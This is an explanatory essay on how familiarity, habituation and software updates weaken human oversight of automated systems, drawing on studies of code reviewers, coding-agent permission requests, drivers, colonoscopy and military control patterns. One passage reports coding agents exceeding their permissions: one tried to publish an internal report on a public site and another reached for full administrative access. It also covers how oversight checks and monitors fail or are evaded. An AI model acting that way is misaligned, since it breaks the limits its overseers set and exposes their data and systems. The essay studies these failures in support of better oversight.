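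A reviewer's trust in a program may be justified even when their catch rate falls. If the program has improved, the reviewer may sensibly check less, and fewer errors may still get through. Sometimes stepping in does harm. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick when a catapult launches them from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle, and manual correction makes a crash more likely.

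Automation bias and habituation are harder to tell apart because both lower the catch rate. But automation bias can affect someone the first time they use a system, while habituation needs repetition and should ease after a break or when a request looks different. A supervisor could also ask the reviewer, just after an approval, what was in the parcel. A habituated reviewer may not know, while a biased one may be able to describe the detail that should have made them stop.

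### Beginners, experts and people in between

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, their term for poor monitoring of an automated task. They found both problems in experts as well as beginners, and found automation bias in teams too. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

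Complacency appeared when operators had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for their attention. This helps explain why practice does not cure it. Practice does not give operators more attention, and each uneventful hour gives them another reason to direct it to something the machine isn't already doing. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that attention also plays a central part in automation bias. Someone who accepts a wrong recommendation may never have looked for the evidence against it, so a single bad approval can involve both bias and inattention.

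Their conclusion about training seems at odds with the results from West Point, where cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and civilians about 18 percent, after adjusting for other differences between the groups. Both findings could hold if training reduces automation bias without preventing it. The findings may also differ because the cadets were fresh. They judged ten aircraft each, in a survey that typically took 12 minutes, with no other job to do, so the experiment could detect automation bias but left almost no time for habituation.

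In the larger experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, people with moderate experience of AI were the most likely to change their answer after receiving its advice, which suggests that a little familiarity can be worse than none. The rise was steepest for familiarity, by which Horowitz and Kahn mean having heard or read about AI. The chance of changing an answer was 19 percent for the least familiar people, peaked at 29 percent and fell to 22 percent for the most familiar. For factual knowledge of AI, the chance rose only from 22 to 25 percent, then fell to 16 percent. When Horowitz and Kahn combined experience, familiarity and knowledge into one score, people with scores near the average relied on the AI most.

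Another result suggests that people who know more about AI are also better at choosing when to rely on it. Among participants who had done badly in the practice rounds, those with little AI background changed their answers in the right direction about half the time, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with the most. However, this result concerns a first encounter with a new AI adviser, and months of daily work with one could have quite different effects.

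### Code reviewers over seven months

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed the same 400 people over time as they reviewed the work of AI coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share and develop code. When an agent proposes a change to a program, a reviewer can approve it, request changes or comment. Each person had reviewed at least ten such proposals, and together they produced 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025.

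Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths. Reviewers approved 27.9 percent of proposals in the first tenth and 42.4 percent in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Even in the last tenth, more than half of the reviews were comments without a verdict, so reviewers were far from approving everything. Between the first and second half of their reviews, 52 percent of reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less so and 20 percent did not change.

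Reviewers also made 22 percent fewer comments on particular lines of code, down from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and those whose approval rate rose most tended to cut their comments most (ρ = −0.556). Yet the median time between a proposal and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think that proposals waited longer in a queue and were then reviewed more quickly, and they favour habituation under a growing workload as the explanation. That is plausible, but they measured waiting and reading time together, so we can't tell how long anyone spent on the code.

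Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations, including that something changed for everybody as the months passed. For 343 of the reviewers, they predicted approvals from the number of earlier reviews and the date together. The number of reviews made a difference (a mean coefficient of +0.11) and the date made almost none (−0.007). This check is weaker than it looks, because a person's later reviews always have later dates, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, which is little data for separating the two effects.

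Later proposals might also have been easier to review because they were better. They were not generally smaller, since the median number of changed lines stayed flat.

Yu and colleagues tested whether reviewers had become more lenient about all code by collecting 11,415 reviews of human-written proposals from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7 percent of the agents' proposals and 37.8 percent of the human ones. By June, the approval rate for agents' proposals was about 10 percentage points higher than for human ones, because approvals of human code had fallen. This is good evidence against general leniency, although the comparison pools all reviewers instead of comparing each reviewer's own decisions.

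None of these checks measures the quality of the code. The agents' makers updated them during 2025, and if the agents improved while human programmers did not, careful reviewers would also have approved more agent code and no more human code. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the rise in approvals would then be rational. They count the shorter comments against this explanation, because a reviewer with justified trust should inspect the code as closely as before. But comments also depend on what a reviewer finds. Someone who read every line of better code would have less to criticize and would approve more of it.

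The study shows that reviewers changed only when reviewing AI-written code. It can't show whether they caught fewer errors, because nobody counted the errors. One way to find out would be to plant known faults in some proposals.

### Fifty requests in one session

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use its coding agent in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the command shown in one of the agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did no damage.

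Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, stopped the command. The share was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

Habituation would produce this decline, but so would tiredness. Each tester received only one planted command, so the figures also compare different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers stopped safe commands, so it isn't clear whether the few who stopped the planted one were good at spotting danger or just refused more requests.

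The early figure may be more worrying than the later one. If these rates held in ordinary work, people would let through 83 out of 100 dangerous commands early in a session and 95 after 50 requests. Repetition makes the check worse, but people already miss most dangerous commands before the fiftieth request. Some testers may have brought the habit from earlier work, and others may never have expected a permission request to matter.

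The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so programmers with real files at risk might check commands more carefully. But people who know that someone is evaluating them often take more care than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment to explain why it was replacing user approval with an automatic check as the default for most subscribers. That check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and the testers stopped only 6 commands that it would have let through.

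The experiment measures repetition within one session, not long experience. It can't show whether someone who has had hundreds of sessions, like the most experienced users in Anthropic's February study, would do better or worse than a newcomer at the same point in the day.

In Anthropic's records of ordinary use, users approve 97 percent of permission requests, although they reject a far larger share of the agent's plans. The approval rate means little by itself, but users' settings are more informative. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic considers many of these rules broad enough to allow almost any command. A user who gets tired of requests can therefore stop receiving them, and a dangerous command may then run without the user being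 asked.

### What programmers notice about themselves

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 programmers about how they handle permission requests, then surveyed a larger group. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time, and 25.2 percent described their attention as limited or declining. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

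Not all of their reasons suggest habituation. Nearly a third (31.8 percent) said they watch an agent less closely once it has performed reliably, which may be justified trust. Some interviewees relax when the agent works in an isolated environment where it can do little damage, which is sensible as long as the isolation holds. Others don't read the output because they are in a hurry. One, with three hours to deliver something, described letting the agent generate it and shipping it unread after a test worked. That programmer might read every line when there is more time. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what a user wants.

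Of the respondents, 76.6 percent also said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent said they look harder at unexpected requests. If that is accurate, their attention drops mainly where little can go wrong. Anthropic's experiment gives some reason for doubt, because most testers approved its planted command even though it was clearly dangerous. The testers and the survey respondents were different people in different situations. But the 70.1 percent of respondents who said they pay close attention to permissions may overestimate how closely they look, because people can't report requests they failed to notice. The respondents were also volunteers, many of whom the researchers found through professional contacts and social media, so the percentages may not hold for programmers in general.

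### Drivers over a month

Driving studies can record where people's hands and eyes go over several weeks, which neither the testers nor the survey can show. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, lent Volvos to 29 commuters in the Boston area for four weeks each. The car's Pilot Assist controls speed, following distance and steering within a lane, but the driver must still watch the road and hold the wheel. Cameras recorded how often drivers were eating, grooming, using a phone or doing something else that occupies the hands and eyes. Volvo's software changed twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups.

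| Share of highway driving time spent distracted | With Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | With Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Without automation, weeks 1–2 | Without automation, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| Group B | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| Group C | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

At first, drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, as one would expect of people who don't yet trust the system. By the second fortnight they were more distracted with it. Drivers in group C were distracted about a third of the time from the beginning.

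Group C differed from the others in several ways. Its drivers had newer software and spent more time on highways. The researchers stressed the system's benefits when training them, whereas the other groups heard more about its limits. Group C used Pilot Assist for about 26 hours in total, compared with about 3 hours for each of the other groups, so its drivers may have got through the cautious phase in a few days. In the journal version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), Reagan and colleagues suggest that plenty of time on roads where the system works well may explain the early distraction.

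The increase in groups A and B is based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers in group B used Pilot Assist for a total of only about 36 minutes, so 24.7 percent is roughly nine minutes of distraction. For group A, it is about eleven minutes. Both groups also used the system less than in the first two weeks, and the drivers who kept using it may have been those who trusted it most from the start. An earlier report, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, found the same pattern, but it used an earlier version of group A's data, so it does not independently confirm the result.

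*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes a second field study. Researchers at MIT and IIHS, an American road safety institute, observed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla for a month. The car's Autopilot checked for attention only through a steering-wheel sensor that detected turning force. If the sensor detected none, the car showed a reminder, then sounded alarms, and finally slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

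Between the first week and the fourth, reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 percent, but the number escalating to alarms fell by 64 percent. Drivers had learned how long they could wait and how small a nudge the sensor would register. Around the time of the reminders, they looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. These drivers improved over the month if judged by how quickly they responded to the car, but they paid less attention to the road.

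Not all the evidence from cars supports this. In an experiment by the AAA Foundation, an American road safety charity, drivers had a higher mental workload with partial automation than without it, which may mean they were paying more attention to their surroundings. After six to eight weeks of practice, the effect depended on the type of road. Reagan and colleagues describe a similar study in which practice lowered drivers' workload when they used the automation, but only on a simple stretch of highway. A lower workload might mean growing skill or fading attention, but these drivers still made an effort where the road was demanding.

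None of the driving studies measured a catch rate. Glancing at a phone may be safer when the car is steering than when the driver is, and Reagan and colleagues say it is unclear whether partial automation makes driving safer overall.

### Which experience does the harm

The most harmful kind of experience is probably a long run of approvals that all seem to turn out well. The operator gets practice in approving but very little in spotting errors, and better systems produce longer runs. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. The effect should be strongest when dangerous requests look like harmless ones, when the operator has other work to attend to, and when they never hear about the errors they let through.

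Anna, the experienced customs reviewer, has a partial defence, because customs opens parcels and tells her what was inside. Her knowledge can also make up for a lot of lost attention. She checks the parcels with foil, which include 40 of the program's 50 errors, while a newcomer who picks parcels at random looks at about 5 errors. If habituation made Anna overlook half of the errors she looks at, she would still catch 20, while the newcomer would catch at most about 5. But if she caught only 5 percent, like the testers after 50 requests, she would catch 2, and an attentive newcomer would do better.

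Familiarity therefore weakens control when the attention operators lose outweighs the knowledge they gain. This is most likely when experience teaches them little about the system's errors, such as clicking through similar requests or learning how to silence a reminder. A year of finding out which approvals were wrong should do much less harm, and may well improve control. The studies support this only indirectly, because none tracked the same operators' knowledge, attention and share of errors caught over a long period.

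The evidence that this applies to weapons is weaker still. The aircraft experiments used a military task but lasted only minutes, and the longer studies all come from software and cars. An air defence crew works under some of the same conditions, with long quiet watches, many harmless radar tracks and few real attacks. But it also has stricter training and far more to lose from a mistake, which could keep it more attentive than a programmer.

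The people who have grown used to a system, however, may not be the ones at the controls, as the Patriot's history shows. The lieutenant who made the decision about the British Tornado had had little time to become complacent. The familiarity that weakened the lieutenant's control was largely that of the army, which had come to trust the automatic mode enough to cut its crews' training.

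## What keeps experienced operators in control when systems and conditions change?

The US Army's trust in the Patriot dated from a war twelve years before the lieutenant fired on the Tornado. Any operator's experience can go out of date in the same way. Operators learn how one version of a system behaves in the places where they use it, while they can still do the task without it. The software, the surroundings and the operator's skill can all change afterwards without the operator noticing.

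### Updates that move the errors

Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, had people work with a program until they learned where it made mistakes, then replaced it with a more accurate version. If the new version made mistakes where the old one had been right, the people and the program together did worse than before until the people adjusted. Updates that kept to the old pattern of mistakes improved their joint results.

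Suppose the makers of Anna's customs program release an update. She still has five hours to check 100 of every 1,000 parcels, and she picks the 100 that contain foil. Another 100 contain bottles. For simplicity, assume that no parcel contains both and that she catches every error in the parcels she checks.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 100 parcels with foil | 40 | 4 |
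| Errors on 100 parcels with bottles | 0 | 21 |
| Errors on the other 800 | 10 | 5 |
| All errors | 50 | 30 |
| Errors that get past Anna if she checks the foil | 10 | 26 |
| Errors that get past Anna if she checks the bottles | 50 | 9 |

The update raises the program's accuracy from 95 to 97 percent, but the accuracy of Anna and the program together falls from 99 to 97.4 percent. She keeps checking foil, where few errors remain, and trusts the program on bottles because it used to be right about them. If she knew about the change, she could check the bottles, and the update would leave customs slightly better off than before. But if customs never opens the parcels it clears, she will never hear about the dangerous bottles that the program let through.

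Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update fits what users have learned:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right.

The old program was right about 950 parcels. If the 21 errors on bottles are the only new ones, the new program is right about 929 of those, so its compatibility is 97.8 percent. That is high, but a single score can't show that all 21 new errors are in parcels Anna has learned not to check.

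Developers can improve compatibility by penalising a program during training for mistakes that its predecessor did not make, but they usually have to give up some accuracy. More training data can make a program more accurate and still leave compatibility low. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tries to improve the trade-off by fitting the update to each user. In one test, which used groups from a dataset in place of real users, the improvement ranged from about 4 percent for some groups to about 60 percent for another.

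A recent update to the automatic check in Anthropic's coding agent had a similarly mixed effect. Anthropic strengthened the check after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it. On a separate set of attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. The update is an improvement overall, but not for a user who had learned to rely on the check in one of the cases it now misses.

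Long experience can make it harder to notice such a change. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, compare people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy with a standard formula:

new belief = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f).

Here p is a person's starting estimate of the AI's accuracy, S is the number of past cases that estimate counts as, and c and f are the AI's correct and false answers since then. Suppose Anna has seen the program handle 1,000 bottles and believes it is right about 99 percent of them. A newcomer guesses 90 percent and weights that guess as 10 cases. After the update, customs opens the next 100 bottles and finds that the program was right about 79. The newcomer's estimate falls to 80 percent, close to the truth, while Anna's falls only to about 97 percent. Her reasoning would be sound if the program hadn't changed, so someone has to tell her that it has.

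People may adjust their expectations of an AI less than the formula recommends. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people, who reported after each one how often they expected the AI to be right. In 67.3 percent of cases, the reported expectation did not change. It was more likely to change when the result was further from what the person had expected. Some of the unchanged reports may be due to rounding. One more success should raise an expectation of 80 percent, with the weight of 10 cases, only to about 82 percent, so the figure doesn't prove that people ignored the evidence.

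### Systems that learn in use

A weapon that kept learning in the field would in effect receive frequent, unannounced updates. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* explains that this would weaken certification, which establishes that a system meets its requirements under particular conditions at a particular time. The enemy could also use camouflage or electronic warfare to distort what the weapon learns. The article calls for limits on where and when such weapons operate, continuous monitoring, and reliable ways to switch them off or reassess them.

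This argument is about future weapons. The article's examples from Ukraine include drones that reportedly attacked without a human in the loop, but according to the article, those drones were not adapting to battlefield data. Its proposals would also be hard to carry out in the conditions that make autonomy attractive, since nobody can monitor a weapon that has lost its radio link. Retraining only between missions avoids that problem but makes the weapon slower to adapt.

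Some civilian software already learns during use. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns when to consult its user. Five approvals for one minor file make the agent less likely to ask about that file again, and three refusals for another make it more cautious with that file. Users can also set fixed limits that the agent cannot unlearn.

Shukla and colleagues tested the agent with simulated developers. For a cautious developer, another AI model labeled 4 of 11 operations as needing a check-in. The agent checked in on 6, including all 4, while Claude Code, following written rules, checked in on only 2. For a permissive developer, the model labeled no operations as needing a check-in, but the agent still checked in on 4.

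The test can't show what happens when a real user stops reading the requests. It counted developers as wanting fewer check-ins if they had approved at least 90 percent of past requests. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of requests, so many of them would qualify, including those who approve everything out of habit. The agent would then ask these habitual approvers less often, even though they had never judged whether it deserved their trust.

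### New surroundings

Familiarity can mislead an operator even if the software stays the same. Van Diggelen and colleagues imagine a person at a base who plans a drone's low flight over a village. The person knows where the sacred buildings are and routes the drone around them. Then the drone comes across a funeral procession. It follows its instructions exactly, but the person never considered this situation, so they may have lost meaningful control over what the drone does.

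A system's good record can make its errors on unfamiliar cases more dangerous. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a usually reliable medical program that is given a kind of case missing from its training data. The program reports a low risk of cancer with high confidence, and a busy doctor stops considering other possibilities. People are less likely to catch such an error when the system is usually reliable, when they have competing tasks, or when they are at the end of a long shift.

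### Losing the skill to work without the machine

People often need to be able to do a task themselves to notice when a machine gets it wrong. The best-known recent evidence that AI can weaken this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can help by marking possible growths on the screen.

Four Polish centres introduced an AI program for colonoscopy at the end of 2021, then used it or not depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the program's introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4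 percent of 648 patients afterwards.

The doctors worked without AI in nearly half of the examinations in the later period, so regular unaided work did not prevent the decline. But the comparison was not randomized, and the later patients were slightly younger and more often male. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but the season or other differences between patients might still explain part of it. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss and treated this one as an early signal.

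A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
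| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' results were about the same before they had the AI program and after they stopped using it. The program helped them while they used it, but they seem to have learned little from it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss might therefore be temporary. The trial's results are also consistent with a real decline, because the margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. Neither study measured how many of the program's mistakes doctors caught. Even a temporary loss could matter to a drone operator, who may have to work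 without the software as soon as an enemy jams the link.

### Practising on failures

Training can show operators failures they might otherwise never see. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced the aid missing a fault, while the others only learned that it might fail.

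People who had experienced the aid missing faults relied less blindly on its alarms and overlooked fewer faults when it gave no alarm. But their caution did not extend to its diagnoses, which they checked no more carefully and were just as likely to follow when wrong.

This study is small, but it suggests that trainers have to stage each important kind of failure separately. They would also have to revise the exercises after every update. A course based on the old customs program would teach Anna to look for foil, which is now the wrong habit.

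Instruction may also help. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, describes a flight-simulator study in which people who were taught about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than those who weren't. Like the West Point results, this suggests that instruction can reduce automation bias, although *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that instruction cannot prevent it.

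The same simulator study found that crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals, which is a reason not to rely on a second reviewer alone. Two reviewers who each catch half of the errors independently will together catch three quarters, but if both trust the same screen for the same reasons, they may catch little more than one would.

### Planted errors and fresh reviewers

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers measured attention once, using a planted command. An organisation could plant errors regularly and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Anna would then practise spotting errors as well as approving, and her manager could track the catch rate over time.

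Measuring Anna's catch rate reliably takes many planted errors. If her true rate is 80 percent, a test with 20 planted errors has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, and one with 100 has a margin of about 8. At three minutes each, reviewing 100 planted errors also takes five hours of her time.

Which errors testers plant matters more than how many. If customs planted 20 errors in parcels with foil after the update, Anna would catch all 20, while 26 real errors got past her. Testers therefore have to look for the new version's weaknesses before choosing which errors to plant. If real errors are very rare, most of the errors a reviewer finds will be planted, and the reviewer could learn to treat a real one as a test. With weapons, planted targets belong only in exercises, because someone might act on them in a real operation.

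Replacing reviewers before they tire is simpler. If repetition caused the decline in Anthropic's experiment, a fresh reviewer every few dozen requests might keep the catch rate near its early level, but five out of six dangerous commands would still get through. Frequent replacement also loses what the last reviewer knew about the system. Customs could avoid some of that loss by moving Anna between several programs she already knows, but would then have to keep her up to date on all of them.

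### Showing uncertainty

Designers can also have a system display its confidence in each answer. Zhang and colleagues, cited by Biswas and colleagues, found that such displays can calibrate people's trust, but that this does not guarantee better results from the person and the AI together. To improve the result, a person who correctly distrusts an answer must also know a better one.

Cases that are hard for the machine are often hard for the person too. In the ship-navigation experiments in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the researchers made the automated advice wrong more often in difficult situations, because they thought real systems would probably behave this way. If so, a confidence display would direct operators to the cases where they can contribute least.

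An uncertainty display can also send operators to the wrong cases. If the new customs program reports high confidence about bottles, the display will direct Anna's attention elsewhere. The display helps most with errors that the system can flag as likely, so it would offer little protection against the cancer result reported with high confidence.

### Matching control to attention and predictability

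Van Diggelen and colleagues argue more broadly that control is meaningful only when people have enough mental capacity for their part of the work and the machine is predictable enough where they use it. They describe five patterns of control for military systems. The last column of the table adds what could make an operator's knowledge insufficient or out of date.

| Pattern | What people do | What this demands of them | What can undermine it |
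|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Real-time control | One person directs or supervises the machine as it acts | An accurate picture of the situation | A slow or broken link |
| 2. Distributed real-time control | A team does this together | A picture that is complete across the team | One member working from old information |
| 3. Prior control | Someone gives exact instructions hours or days ahead | Foreseeing the morally important situations | New surroundings |
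| 4. Goal-based control | Someone sets a goal and the machine chooses how to reach it | Foresight, and an understanding of how the machine pursues goals | New surroundings or a software update |
| 5. Human-machine teaming | People and machines coordinate when necessary | Well-founded trust, and readiness to step in | Any change that makes earlier trust unreliable |

The understanding in pattern 4 need not be technical. People can use a car's navigation system without knowing its algorithms, because they know it will follow roads and basic traffic rules. To control an armed drone that searches for a particular face, an operator would have to know how it treats lookalikes, half-hidden faces and bystanders. Van Diggelen and colleagues think operators are unlikely to know this well enough, so they consider such a weapon insufficiently controllable. They regard pattern 5 as a goal for the future,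 because machines cannot yet work in a team as people do.

They recommend moving to a higher-numbered pattern only for a compelling reason, which may be speed, radio silence, poor communications or a large number of machines. But lower-numbered patterns are better suited to unpredictable and risky tasks, and a battle can be fast, jammed and unpredictable at once. In that case there may be no pattern that fits, and it would be sensible not to use the system there.

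The patterns are proposals for design and testing, and Van Diggelen and colleagues do not report an experiment with them. They could still be useful after an update. For example, a unit that normally sets goals for a vehicle could go back to supervising it in real time for a few weeks, then set goals again once its operators can predict what the new version does. The unit would need more operators during those weeks, and it could not supervise the vehicle in real time without a reliable link.

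### Approving plans instead of single actions

Designers of coding agents can have users decide on the plan behind the commands instead of on each command. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of permission requests, and takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. This is plausible, because plans arrive less often than commands and concern something users know about, their own goals.

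However, a higher rejection rate does not prove better control. Anna and Ben stopped the same number of recommendations, although she caught nine times as many errors. The gap between 39 and 3 percent may also exist because plans are bad more often than permission requests are. If 39 of 100 plans are bad and 3 of 100 requests are harmful, a user who rejects exactly those has perfect control in both cases. Anthropic does not report how many plans or requests deserved rejection. A user may also reject a sound plan because they have changed their mind.

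Some dangerous actions never appear in a plan. Within Anthropic, an agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when that failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Another agent was supposed to set up read-only access to billing but tried to use a role with full administrative control. A careful user could have approved the plan in both cases. An automatic check stopped both actions, but Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

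Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. This gives only moderate support for leaving routine actions to the check, because the comparison covers only flagged sessions, an AI model graded the harm, and people who approve actions manually may do different work from those who don't.

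Programmers also seem to treat code and actions differently. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes. But 61 percent of this group often approve at least one of seven types of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, without close review. Among the other developers, 67 percent do the same, a difference small enough to be chance.

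Developers who knew about the risks tended to review actions less closely. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because people who use agents more may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Developers who inspect diffs, which show exactly what changed in the code, were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review. A preview of what a command will change might help others in the same way.

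The survey relies on self-reported habits, and approving a familiar, harmless action without close review can be reasonable. It therefore can't show how many dangerous actions got through.

Wu and colleagues also asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy. Of 175 answers, 66 percent mentioned reliability, 35 percent mentioned seeing what the agent does and why, 34 percent mentioned limits on what it can do, and 19 percent mentioned being able to undo its mistakes. At least one of the last three, which Wu and colleagues call observable, bounded and reversible autonomy, appeared in 59 percent of answers. These requests make sense for people whose systems keep changing, because limits and an undo function can still work when the user's understanding of the agent is out of date.

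They could also save attention for the decisions that need it. Anthropic found that 8 in 1,000 requests on its public API were irreversible. At that rate, a user with 1,000 requests could spend five minutes reviewing each irreversible one and finish in 40 minutes. Spending five minutes on every request would take 83 hours. The saving depends on sorting the requests correctly, since an irreversible one misclassified as reversible would get no review.

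Soldiers can limit where and when a weapon operates and record what it does, but they can't undo a strike. The closest equivalent to undoing one is a period before impact when someone can still call off the attack, which helps only if that person has a working link and knows what to look for.

### What the law requires of operators

The European Union's AI Act covers civilian systems but exempts those used only for military purposes. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Coding agents usually fall outside the high-risk categories, so these articles don't protect most of their users.

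Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the start for many of those uses until December 2027 at the latest. Since February 2025, providers and deployers have had a more general duty to ensure that their staff know enough about AI.

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires the American armed services to train operators and commanders in what a weapon system can and cannot do under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it, and to review that training periodically. It also requires new testing after changes to a system, including those that come from machine learning. This addresses updates more directly than the two European articles do, though a periodic review of training may still come months after the software has changed.

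Neither the Act nor the directive sets a catch rate that a trained operator must reach. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak standard if people who have only heard that a system may fail overlook more of its failures than people who have seen it fail, as in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues. An employer could claim that Anna has the necessary training because she once took a course on the customs program, even if it taught her to look for foil.
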